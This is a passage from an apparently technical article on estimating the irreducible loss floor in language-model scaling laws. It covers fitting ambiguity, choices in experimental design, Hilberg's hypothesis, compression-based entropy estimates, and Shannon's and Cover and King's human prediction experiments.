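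The way researchers count parameters can also move a fit along the valley. Some studies include the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, and others leave them out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the effect by adding or subtracting a constant from every model's parameter count and refitting. The exponent for model size ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 and the coefficient A rose with it, while the two data constants stayed within their error bars.

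Videau and colleagues also found E hard to estimate, because the other coefficients can easily shift to offset a change in E. A wide range of distinct solutions therefore fit the data almost equally well. In their coupled formula, the exponent k can also offset a change in E.

### Mapping all the near-optimal fits

The usual fitting procedure returns one set of constants and doesn't show how many others fit equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) try to find them all. They define the near-optimal set as every combination of constants whose misfit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible misfit. They call the resulting ambiguity a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well.

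A search from many starting points may miss some of the equally good fits, and it cannot show how close its best fit is to the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, which works with whole regions of possible constants instead of single points.

The formula can be rewritten so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. For a formula in compute alone, the new constants are the floor, the excess loss above the floor at the smallest run, and the fraction of the excess that remains each time compute grows by a fixed ratio. A box of possible values has a lower and an upper limit for each constant. The lower limits give the lowest prediction that any fit in the box can make for a run, and the upper limits give the highest. If the observed loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Converting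 these minimum misses to penalties and averaging them over the runs gives a lower limit on the misfit of every fit in the box.

The algorithm discards a box if this bound is worse than the best fit it has already found. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation on each half, and the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. It stops when the best fit is within the tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes, which proves that no other fit is better by more than the tolerance.

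A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest losses that any near-optimal fit predicts for a larger model. Repeating this at many scales gives an envelope around the extrapolated curve. These bounds are guaranteed only for the formula and the ranges of constants that the user chose to search.

#### A synthetic case

Their clearest example uses ten synthetic runs between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. They found two fits of a floor plus a power law whose fitting errors differ by less than 0.12%, and certified that the better fit's error is within 0.02% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6. Better optimisation could not settle which fit to use.

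This example was designed to be ambiguous. The true curve is a power law with no floor that becomes less steep partway through the range, with an exponent of 0.47 below about 1.7 × 10^18 operations and 0.33 above. A formula with a single exponent can fit the bend as the approach to a floor or largely miss it. The example proves that ambiguity of this size can remain even with perfect optimisation, but it does not show how common it is.

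The certified envelope can also miss the true loss. At 3 × 10^23 operations, every fit within 1% of the optimum predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. The whole envelope is too high because every fit in it assumes one exponent and a constant.

#### Four real sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei then used real training runs: 123 from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 81 from the open Delphi collection, and 149 that Apple researchers trained on a public web data set. They fitted the usual five-constant formula to each set from 3,125 starting points, a procedure close to the original Chinchilla one. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well but predicted the highest or lowest possible loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter.

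Depending on the set, the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. All of them matched the data at least as well as the fit from the standard procedure. The search for extremes was local, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The branch-and-bound method showed that the standard fits had misfits 2% to 180% above the minimum across the four sets. When a standard fit is far above the minimum, other fits can easily be at least as good. A better optimiser would lower the misfit of the standard fit and so exclude some of the extreme fits. The ranges generally narrowed when Mlodozeniec and Frei used more starting points, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

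The rest of the spread is inherent in the data, but nobody has measured its size for these four sets. Measuring it would require a certified envelope at a very tight tolerance, because the standard fits are already within 10^−5 of the minimum. With their Huber setting, that gap corresponds to at most about one percentage point of average error per run. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best fit for the five-constant formula, but they didn't have enough compute to certify an envelope at such tolerances. The figures of 14 and 146 therefore describe the ambiguity that users of the standard procedure face in practice, not the ambiguity that would remain after perfect optimisation.

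### Runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters

The choice of training runs can lengthen the valley of equally good fits. Since the Chinchilla study, many developers have trained all their models at one ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. This may be sensible for training a model, but it makes the separate effects of size and data on the loss hard to estimate.

If D = kN for every run, the formula becomes

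L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

and both penalties are now powers of N alone. If α and β are equal, they merge into one term, ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α. The runs can determine ψ but not how to divide it between A and B. For example, with both exponents at 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, raising A by 100 and lowering B by 285 leaves every prediction at that ratio unchanged. For a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the same change raises the predicted loss by 0.04 nats.

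The exponents in real fits are close but not equal, and the small gap between them helps very little. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the ratio between the two penalties changes by only 18% when models grow 15-fold. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that as the gap shrinks, the problem grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap. For one set of 14 model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, they calculate that the confidence interval for A is on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the interval for ψ.

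E is less affected. Kricheli and colleagues also prove that runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters determine the merged formula, ψ/N^α + E, if they include at least three model sizes. In the three-loss example, such runs gave a definite floor without separating the effects of size and data. Merging the terms introduces little error. If the original Chinchilla constants are taken as true, applying the three-loss formula to models of 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, gives a floor of 1.699, compared with the true value of 1.693.

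When the ratio is fixed and the fitter uses the merged formula, how precisely the fit determines E depends mainly on the range of compute. Keeping all five constants is riskier because one of the two exponents can drift towards zero. A power law with an exponent near zero is almost constant, so the fit can attribute part of the floor to it.

#### Floors from two designs

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. They compared two designs with similar numbers of runs. In the first, every run had one of twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The second was a grid that paired each of ten model sizes with each of twelve amounts of data. Fits to the grid had lower error on held-out runs in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

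The floors from the two designs bear little relation to each other. Each model trained on its data three times, so these floors come from a version of the formula that discounts repeated text.

| Text | Floor, twelve ratios | Floor, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.54 | 0 |
| Cosmopedia | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| RedPajama | 2.16 | 0 |
| peS2o | 2.27 | 0 |
| C4 | 3.09 | 0 |
| Wikipedia, lower-precision arithmetic | 0 | 0.61 |

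The narrow range of ratios does not consistently inflate the floor. It gives the lower floor in the last row, and also for C4 under the ordinary Chinchilla formula, where the floor is 0.41 for the twelve ratios and 1.13 for the grid.

A better explanation is that these models are too small to constrain the floor. The refitted Chinchilla constants, used as a rough guide, give a model with 50 million parameters and 250 million training tokens about 2.8 nats of reducible loss, more than the floor itself. With that much reducible loss, small differences between designs can move the fitted E anywhere in the search range. Several of the zeros are the lowest value the search allowed.

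The table also shows that a fit can predict well and still give the wrong floor. On C4, the grid fit explained 96% of the variance in the held-out losses, and the fit to the twelve ratios explained 82%. But the grid fit's floor is zero, which cannot be the entropy of English web text.

The advantage of grids has not carried over to larger models so far. Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs, and grid-like subsets predicted better in about half of the comparisons.

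### How a careful fitter estimates E

#### Choose runs that bend the curve

Since the estimated floor depends on curvature, widening the range of compute until much of the reducible loss has gone helps most. Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters helps next most, because it separates A from B and reveals errors in the formula that a single ratio would hide.

Kricheli and colleagues give a test that a developer can apply before training. The developer calculates k^−β for each planned ratio k, using a published value of β. The variance of these numbers should be at least (1 + m)²/100, where m is the average of their squares. With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 pass with 1.22 times the required variance, but ratios of 20 and 100 reach only 0.48 times. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, pass easily, but 13 of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked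 fail. The test is approximate and concerns only A and B, so passing it does not mean that E is reliable.

Refitting with part of the grid removed is a direct check on E. When Videau and colleagues kept only the two edges of their grid that took the least compute, the floor rose by 0.41 nats in the additive formula and by only 0.04 in the coupled one. This favours the coupled formula, but the evidence is weaker than the difference suggests, because the coefficient A reached the largest value allowed in both fits to the edges (10^4 for the additive formula and 10^7 for the coupled one). A coefficient held at its limit cannot adjust to compensate for the other constants, so the limits may have influenced both floors.

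Researchers who fit these formulas should report whether any constant ended at a limit of its allowed range or stayed near its starting value. Kricheli and colleagues found that in 183 of their 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the optimiser left both scale constants almost exactly at their starting values and adjusted only the exponents.

#### Hold out the largest runs

A good fit to randomly chosen held-out runs is a weak test of a formula, because those runs lie among the ones used for fitting. On the grids of Videau and colleagues, the additive formula explained more than 99% of the variance in such runs, despite its errors at the grids' corners.

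Holding out the runs with the most compute is a harder test, and it resembles how developers use these formulas. Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. The coupled formula predicted the losses of the held-out runs with an average error of 0.6%, compared with 2.3% for the additive formula. Fitting a separate power law to each group, each with its own constant, gave an error of 1.0%.

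This test can reject a formula, but it has limited power to distinguish between floors. In the first three-loss example, the fits with floors of 1.97, 1.80 and 1.30 predict losses of 2.08, 2.06 and 2.03 for a fourth run with ten times more compute. These predictions differ by about as much as losses vary between seeds. A single run could tell the fits apart if it used a thousand times as much compute as the largest of the original three, since the predictions would then be 2.02, 1.96 and 1.89.

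#### Profile the fit over E

Profiling a fit means holding E at each of a series of values, refitting the other constants each time, and plotting the lowest misfit against E. The table of misses above is a small profile. A sharp minimum means the data determine the floor, while a flat one shows which other floors fit almost as well. Profiling is also easier than searching over all the constants at once, because it fixes the constant that the others most readily compensate for.

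The more runs there are, the less extra error a fit should be allowed. Assuming squared error and normally distributed noise, with ten runs and three constants, the 95% interval for E includes every value whose best fit has a squared error less than about 80% above the minimum. With 240 runs and five constants, the margin is under 2%. The 1% tolerance in Mlodozeniec and Frei's ten-run example was therefore strict, and noise alone would make many more fits plausible than their envelope contains.

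Each loss in such a profile usually comes from a single training run with one random seed. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that their method, like standard practice, takes these losses as given, although a second set of seeds could shift both the best fit and the near-optimal set. Retraining a few of the largest models with different seeds would show how much this matters, because errors in their losses move the floor most.

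#### Report an envelope, and vary the formula

The result should be a range of floors, along with the formula, misfit measure and tolerance that produced it. Giving E to three decimals from a single fit hides these choices. If two formulas are both plausible, the range should cover both. For the runs of Videau and colleagues, the range would cover at least 1.14 to 1.75 nats.

A bootstrap alone, which refits the formula to many random samples of the runs, would give a much narrower range. It captures the effects of noise and of the choice of runs. But every refit uses the same formula, so if the formula has the wrong shape, all the refits will be wrong in similar ways. Adding more runs of the same kind narrows the range without moving it closer to the true value.

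Videau and colleagues repeated their fits on five different subsets of the runs, which tests much the same thing as a bootstrap. The floor's standard deviation across subsets was 0.02 nats under the additive formula and 0.06 nats under the coupled one. The two formulas' floors differed by 0.61 nats, about ten times the larger standard deviation.

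## Checking whether the fitted floor is the entropy of the text

Even a precisely fitted E is the entropy of the text only if larger models with more data would eventually learn the true probability of every next token. We cannot tell from the training runs whether they would, because every run ends with a loss above E.

The fitted floor E may differ from the entropy of language for three reasons. A model predicts from a limited context, and the entropy given that context may be well above the entropy rate. The models in the fit may also share a limitation that scale does not remove, so their loss levels off above the entropy. Finally, a fit uses one body of text and one tokenizer, so even a correct value applies only to that text.

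### Whether each architecture has its own floor

Critics of the entropy reading argue that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one data set, would reach in the limit. A different design could have a different floor, and curve fitting can't show which floor, if any, is the entropy.

The usual reply is that E depends on the data alone if the family of models is flexible enough to approximate any predictor and training finds the good approximations. Entropy is defined as the loss of the best possible predictor, so under these two conditions the family's best loss approaches the entropy as the models grow. This is right, but a fixed context window already breaks the first condition, since a model cannot imitate a predictor that uses text outside the window.

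Comparing architectures gives some evidence on whether the fitted floor depends on the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* reports training three kinds of transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, and measuring the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens. As the training data grew, the losses at short context lengths approached nearly the same curve for all three. Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, approached the same curve, and so did a model based on counts of matching token sequences. If each design had its own floor, the curves should have separated. But the agreement covers only contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, where the problem is easiest.

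Scheibner and colleagues found that three of their four models had almost identical losses on web text beyond 1,000 characters of context. The three models came from different developers, but all are transformers trained on large web collections, so their losses could match because the models share the same limits.

A match between a model's loss and its own average uncertainty, meaning the entropy of the probabilities it gives, does not show that the loss is near the entropy of the text. Scheibner and colleagues found a near match at long context lengths for three of the four models, but any calibrated model would show one, not just a perfect predictor. A model is calibrated if tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn up 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme example of a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency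 in the language. It is perfectly calibrated and its loss equals its average uncertainty, even though it uses none of the information in the context. They also tested 45 public models and found that correcting the calibration lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, so good calibration is normal.

### Hilberg's hypothesis

The limit on context would matter little if additional context stopped helping after a page or so. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that it never does. He reinterpreted the results of Claude Shannon's letter-guessing experiment, which Shannon had taken to level off at about 100 letters. The modern form of Hilberg's hypothesis concerns the block entropy H(n), the total uncertainty about a text of n characters:

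H(n) = hn + A·n^β, with 0 < β < 1

Here h is the entropy rate, A is a constant, and β is a different exponent from the β in the scaling law. Dividing by n gives an average of h + A·n^(β−1) per character, which approaches h slowly. If β is 0.8, the text must be 32 times longer to halve the second term.

Hilberg believed that h = 0 and that β was about 0.5. A text four times as long would then contain only twice as much information, so the information per character would halve. The loss per character would have no positive floor, because a perfect predictor could get arbitrarily close to zero with enough context. E would instead reflect how much context the models had and how well they used it.

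The power-law term does not require h to be zero. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, leaves h free and illustrates the hypothesis with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a fact chosen from an endless list of yes-or-no facts, together with its value. The value is a coin flip the first time a fact comes up and fully predictable after that. Some facts are common and most are rare, so new ones keep appearing but less and less often, which produces the n^β term. The choice of the next fact stays just as uncertain throughout, so h is positive.

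Dębowski also proves that if text follows the hypothesis, a model's excess loss over h cannot shrink faster than D^−(1−β) as the training data D grows. Compression experiments put β at about 0.8, which would limit the data exponent in the scaling law to 0.2. The Chinchilla fits give higher values, 0.28 in the original and 0.37 in the refit. If all these figures are correct, E cannot equal h. One explanation is that E lies above h, so the loss never gets close enough to h to break the limit. Another is that the true data exponent is smaller than the fitted one, but a smaller exponent usually goes with a lower floor. Either way, E would be too high as an estimate of the entropy rate. The least certain figure is 0.8, because it comes from a compression program whose own limits may have affected it.

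Because nobody knows h, fitting the power law to per-character losses runs into the same trade-off between floor and exponent as fitting a scaling law. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, avoid this by measuring how much one block of text helps to predict the next. For two adjacent blocks of n characters, the shared information is

2H(n) − H(2n) = (2 − 2^β)·A·n^β

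and h cancels. Using four open models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found that earlier text carried useful information at every distance they measured, and that the pattern looked alike at short and long distances. This supports the power-law term. It leaves h open, since the method works by removing h.

### Estimates from compression

Compression gives another estimate of the entropy rate, because no program can compress text, on average, to fewer bits than its entropy. In *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited*, Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016) compressed news archives and novels in six languages, including an English archive of 7.8 billion characters. They used PPM (prediction by partial matching), which predicts each character from the few before it, using counts from the text processed so far. They compressed longer and longer pieces of each archive and extrapolated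 the number of bits per character to infinite length.

The complete English archives compressed to between 1.32 and 1.60 bits per character. Extrapolating with Hilberg's formula gave a common entropy rate of 1.30 bits per character for English. A second formula applies the same expression to the logarithm of the rate, so it approaches its limit more slowly. It gave 1.13 bits and fitted better, with an average error across all the data sets of 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for Hilberg's formula.

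Takahira and colleagues considered an entropy rate of zero highly unlikely, though they could not exclude it. They plotted the logarithm of the rate so that the second formula became a straight line ending at the entropy rate. If the entropy rate were zero, the points should have fallen steeply as the archives grew, but the points for the largest archives bent slightly upwards.

Given later results from language models, both estimates look far too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a recent open model, reaches 0.48 bits per byte on new web pages. The difference between news archives and web pages seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than a factor of two.

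The better explanation is that the extrapolation found the compressor's floor. Lufkin and colleagues point out that the program always predicted from a short, fixed context, and the version Takahira and colleagues used allowed at most 32 characters. More text gave it better statistics for short contexts but no access to longer ones. In theory, PPM with unlimited context reaches the entropy rate of any source whose statistics are stable, so it has the flexibility that the reply to the critics requires. The cap on context removes that guarantee. For the same reason, the upward bend in the points is weak evidence against h = 0. A scaling fit to transformers could go wrong in the same way, even if its fitting error is small.

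### Estimates from longer context

Scheibner and colleagues increase the context length, which is closer to what Hilberg's hypothesis describes. The loss was still falling on English Wikipedia at the longest contexts they tested, and on web text at about 10,000 characters. The loss fell much more slowly than the data at short contexts would suggest, and more slowly than Hilberg's square root implies.

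A loss that keeps falling as the context grows is consistent with h = 0 but does little to distinguish it from a positive h. Suppose the loss on the next character is 0.50 bits when the context length n is 10,000 characters. One curve falls to zero as n^−0.1, and another falls to 0.30 bits with its excess shrinking as n^−0.25. Both curves have the same slope at 10,000 characters.

| Context in characters | Loss if h = 0 | Loss if h = 0.30 |
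|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Even at ten times the tested context, the two curves would differ by less than 0.02 bits.

The fall also has more than one possible cause. Distant passages may bear directly on the next word, or a longer text may make it clearer what kind of document it is. In the second case, the loss would level off once the model had identified the topic and style. Scheibner and colleagues argue that since the loss has not yet levelled off on web text, the uncertainty left when it does must be less than half a bit per character.

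They also looked for long-range structure without a language model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In the web text, the information that one character gives about another fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.12 and was still measurable thousands of characters away. In Wikipedia text, this information was smaller and dropped more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters. The long-range dependence is therefore not an artefact of the models, though it can extend further than one passage directly influences another.

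Poetry had a clearly higher loss than the other texts, and its loss seemed to reach a real plateau. However, Scheibner and colleagues tested poems in strings of 2,048 tokens, half the length they used for web text and Wikipedia. They also note that the difference could come from how much of each genre the models had seen in training.

The web result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the sample includes only pages of at least 4,096 tokens, which may be more repetitive than ordinary pages. Takahira and colleagues avoided many freely available collections because long repeated passages distort entropy estimates. Second, models learn to use long context late in training. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, loss at short contexts soon approached its final value, while loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. The measured losses are therefore probably furthest above the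 entropy at long contexts, and a better model might show a steeper fall as context grows.

#### Two theories from 2026

The idea that models learn to use distant text late is central to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. In this theory, each context length n has its own floor, H_n, which approaches the entropy rate as

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

The measured values of γ are 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. At γ = 0.265, halving the distance to the entropy rate takes about 14 times as much context. Both exponents come from power laws fitted to the losses without subtracting H_∞. If H_∞ is well above zero, subtracting it would give larger exponents.

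A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the statistical link between tokens that far apart is detectable in its training data. These links weaken with distance, and weaker links take more data to distinguish from sampling noise. For the Wikipedia articles, the theory implies that using ten times more context takes about 76 times more training data. Under this theory, the loss from limited data comes mostly from context that the model has not yet learned to use.

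Under this theory, while the usable context is much shorter than the window, the loss follows a power law whose limit is the entropy rate, H_∞. Once the usable context fills the window, the loss levels off at a higher value set by the window. Fitting E to runs from the first stage alone could therefore give a floor that no model with that window can reach, while including runs from the second stage would give the limited-context entropy. The experiments support the theory only for contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, and it may not hold for the windows of thousands of tokens that current models use.

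*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory in which the entropy rate is positive. It treats a text as a tree, in which the whole text splits into at most K parts and each part splits again, down to single tokens. If every way of placing the divisions is equally likely, the entropy of the tree grows in proportion to the length of the text. For K = 4, the entropy rate is about 2.5 nats per token. The loss of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit.

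The match is close, but it is between different quantities. The entropy of the tree measures the ways a text can be divided, not the ways it can be worded, and the model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy of the stories. The theory is not evidence against h = 0, because the proportional growth follows from the rule for splitting. The stories were at most about 2,500 tokens long, so they could show little about the limit of long context.

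Zhong and colleagues provide good evidence that the floor depends on the kind of text. The value of K that best described the texts was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones, 4 for fiction and 6 for modern poetry, and the model's loss rose with K. A scaling fit to a mixture of genres gives a weighted average of their floors, so changing the mixture changes E even if the language and the models stay the same.

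### Upper bounds from existing models

Any model's expected loss on unseen text is an upper bound on the entropy of that text at the model's context length, because the KL divergence is never negative. This bound requires no extrapolation, and one good model of any architecture is enough to set it. If a fitted floor lies above a loss that some model has already reached on the same text with no more context, the fit is wrong.

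The bound can fail if the passages were in the model's training data. It also applies to the average over all such text, and a small sample may happen to be easier than that average.

Pooling the predictions of several models can tighten the bound without further training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored three models of 9.7 billion parameters that differed only in their random seeds. Their average loss was 0.446 nats per byte, and the loss of their pooled prediction was 0.435. At least 0.011 nats of the average loss was therefore reducible, whatever the true floor. But pooling cannot remove errors that all the models share. If the floor is 0.317, the three models have 0.129 nats of reducible loss on average, and pooling removes only about 8% of it.

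Researchers can use existing models to show that a proposed floor is too high, but no comparable method gives a lower bound that could show it is too low.

### Floors for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined a fitted floor with an upper bound of this kind. To reduce the chance that the models had trained on the text, they took 96 passages from an August 2026 web crawl, choosing pages that mentioned a date from June to August. These pages could still contain older quotations and boilerplate. They gave each model up to 1,024 tokens of each passage and used the first 64 only as context.

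They then fitted a single floor, E, to the average losses of 28 groups of models from five families, giving each family its own power laws in model size. The best fit was E = 0.317 nats per byte. They also refitted the power laws at fixed values of E and kept every value whose squared error was at most about 26% above the minimum, which gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues lowered the upper end of the range to 0.334, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss on the same passages. The upper end is therefore a measured loss, while the central value of 0.317 and the lower end of 0.260 are extrapolations.

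The estimate of how much a model could still improve depends heavily on the choice of floor. If the floor is 0.317, only 5% of the DeepSeek model's loss is reducible, compared with 22% if it is 0.260. At the upper end, none of the loss would be reducible, since that value is the model's own loss.

Two features of the fit make 0.317 an uncertain estimate of the text's entropy. The fit assumes that all five families share one floor, so it cannot test whether each has its own. The formula also has no term for the amount of training data, so the constant may include some loss from limited data, as in other fits that use only model size. This would make the floor higher than the entropy.

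The same method gave a floor of 0.385 nats per byte on C4, an older collection of web pages, where the lowest measured loss was 0.417. A separate study in the paper used models that read one byte at a time and see at most 512 bytes. For that study, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of public models. The upper end of their range was 0.638, the measured loss of Moonshot's open model Kimi-K2-Base.

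The 512-byte figures appear to come from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, rather than the August 2026 crawl. The upper bound is less secure for these figures because Kimi-K2-Base may have trained on some of the pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base did better than Kimi-K2-Base on the August passages but worse in the 512-byte test, where it scored 0.682. The reversal could be due to prior exposure to the pages or to differences in how well each model handles short contexts.

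### Comparison with the Chinchilla floor

The table gives all of these estimates in bits per byte, assuming four to five bytes per token for the Chinchilla rows.

| Text and context | Extrapolated floor | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 (lower end 0.375) | 0.481 |
| C4 web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.556 (lower end 0.461) | 0.602 |
| Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 |
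| Chinchilla training text, original fit (1.69 nats per token) | 0.49 to 0.61 | – |
| Chinchilla training text, refit (1.82 nats per token) | 0.53 to 0.66 | – |

The floors are broadly similar, which is mild evidence that the Chinchilla value is roughly right. A more precise check isn't possible this way, because changing the text alone changes the loss by as much as the floors differ. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, has a loss 21% higher on the C4 passages than on the August 2026 passages, although both sets are English web pages cleaned in similar ways.

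The amount of context also affects the loss. Kimi-K2-Base scores 0.491 bits per byte on the August passages and 0.638 in the 512-byte windows, which is 30% higher. The shorter context probably accounts for much of the difference, but the text also changed, so these data do not isolate the effect of context. The August measurements also leave out the first 64 tokens of each passage, where prediction is hardest, whereas the Chinchilla floor is an average that starts from no context. That alone would make the Chinchilla floor somewhat higher.

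The measured loss of 0.481 on the August passages is below the entire range for either Chinchilla floor. In the units of the original fit, it is about 1.57 nats per token, using the 4.7 bytes per token that one common tokenizer averages on those passages. Neither 1.69 nor 1.82 can therefore be used as a constant of English, because an existing model has a lower loss on at least one sample of ordinary web pages. Either value could still be the entropy of the Chinchilla training text, since nobody has shown a model with a lower loss on that text with the same context.

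## Estimating human prediction from letter guessing and betting

For decades people were the best available predictors of text, so early estimates of the entropy of English came from asking them to guess the next letter or bet on it. Researchers often use the same experiments to estimate the human predictor loss.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar text one symbol at a time. The text used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The subject saw the text so far and kept guessing the next symbol until they got it right. Shannon recorded only the number of guesses, which is the rank of the correct symbol in the subject's order of preference. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8. Most mistakes came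 at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

The ranks contain all the information in the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the passage from the ranks alone, because a rank of 3 means that the correct letter is the twin's third guess. The list of ranks therefore has the same entropy as the text, and its entropy is easier to bound because most of its entries are 1.

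Let q_i be the share of letters that the subject found on guess i. If F is the entropy of the next letter given the context, Shannon's bounds are

Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Both sums run from 1 to 27, with q_28 set to zero. Suppose a subject guesses 70% of the letters correctly on the first try, 20% on the second and 10% on the third.

| Guess | Share of letters | Term in lower bound | Term in upper bound |
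|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.332 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.68 bits | 1.16 bits |

The two totals correspond to two different texts that would produce the same ranks. In the first, half of the letters are certain, 20% are an even choice between two letters, and 30% are an even choice among three, which gives an entropy of 0.68 bits per letter. In the second, the three likeliest letters have chances of 70%, 20% and 10% at every position, which gives 1.16 bits per letter.

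Shannon took 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 14 letters of context, the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter. With 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 of the 100 letters on the first try, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits. These figures are rough because each comes from one subject guessing 100 letters. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney recalculated the bounds for 100 letters of context and got 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts, but 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing the gaps in the counts for rare guess ranks.

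The upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses, since the twin can always rebuild the text, but the lower bound requires an ideal guesser, who names letters in order of their true probability. If a text were completely predictable but a subject needed two guesses for half of the letters, the formula would give a "lower bound" of 1 bit for an entropy of zero. Shannon knew this, but rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to more than make up for imperfect guessing. That may be true of his subject at 100 letters of context, but 0.6 bits is still not a proven minimum for the entropy of English.

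### From guesses to bets

The bounds are far apart because the ranks don't record how confident the subject was. A correct first guess gets rank 1 whether the subject was sure of it or only slightly preferred it to the alternatives.

Mahoney tried to find where the true value falls between the bounds by having a small neural network play the game. The network gives a probability for every letter, so its actual loss can be compared with the bounds computed from its ranks. The loss lay between 62% and 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one, and this percentage fell as the network improved. Mahoney assumed that a good human predictor would be below 60%, which puts the entropy of Shannon's text at about 1.1 bits or less. That assumption is a long extrapolation from a network that saw only the last five characters.

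Thomas Cover and Roger King (1978) instead asked people to bet. A player starts with one unit of capital and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 times its value, and the player loses the other stakes. The player then divides the new capital among the symbols to bet on the next one.

Let b_k be the fraction of capital that the player had put on the symbol that came up at position k. After n letters the capital is

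S_n = 27^n · b_1 · b_2 · … · b_n

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

(1/n) log₂ S_n = log₂ 27 − L, where L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ b_k

L is the usual loss formula with the player's stakes in place of a model's probabilities. The player's loss is therefore log₂ 27 (4.755 bits) minus the growth rate of the capital. A player who always bets half of the capital on the correct letter multiplies the capital by 13.5 with each letter, which is a growth rate of 3.755 bits per letter and a loss of 1 bit per letter.

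The stakes reveal a player's beliefs only if the player bets in proportion to those beliefs. Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* shows why this strategy maximizes growth. The expected growth rate is log₂ 27 minus the entropy, minus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the stakes, so it is highest when the two match. A player who wanted the largest expected winnings would put everything on the most likely letter and lose it all the first time a different letter came up. Subjects therefore have to understand that the goal is steady growth.

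Cover and King had twelve people bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that the experiment used a lead-in of 1,490 characters and that the players' losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. A weighted average of everyone's bets had a loss of 1.25. In a second experiment, with 220 letters from a popular psychology book, two people had losses of 1.26 and 1.30.

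The textbook gives the result of the first experiment as 1.34 bits, which is what we would get by averaging the twelve players' final capital. Capital grows exponentially, so the best player ends up with nearly all of it, and dividing that player's capital by 12 raises the loss by only log₂(12)/75, or 0.05 bits, from 1.29 to 1.34. If Cover and King calculated it this way, 1.34 mostly reflects the best player's score. Some later papers describe it as the players' average, but it can hardly be the average of their scores, because eleven of the twelve would have had to tie for the best.

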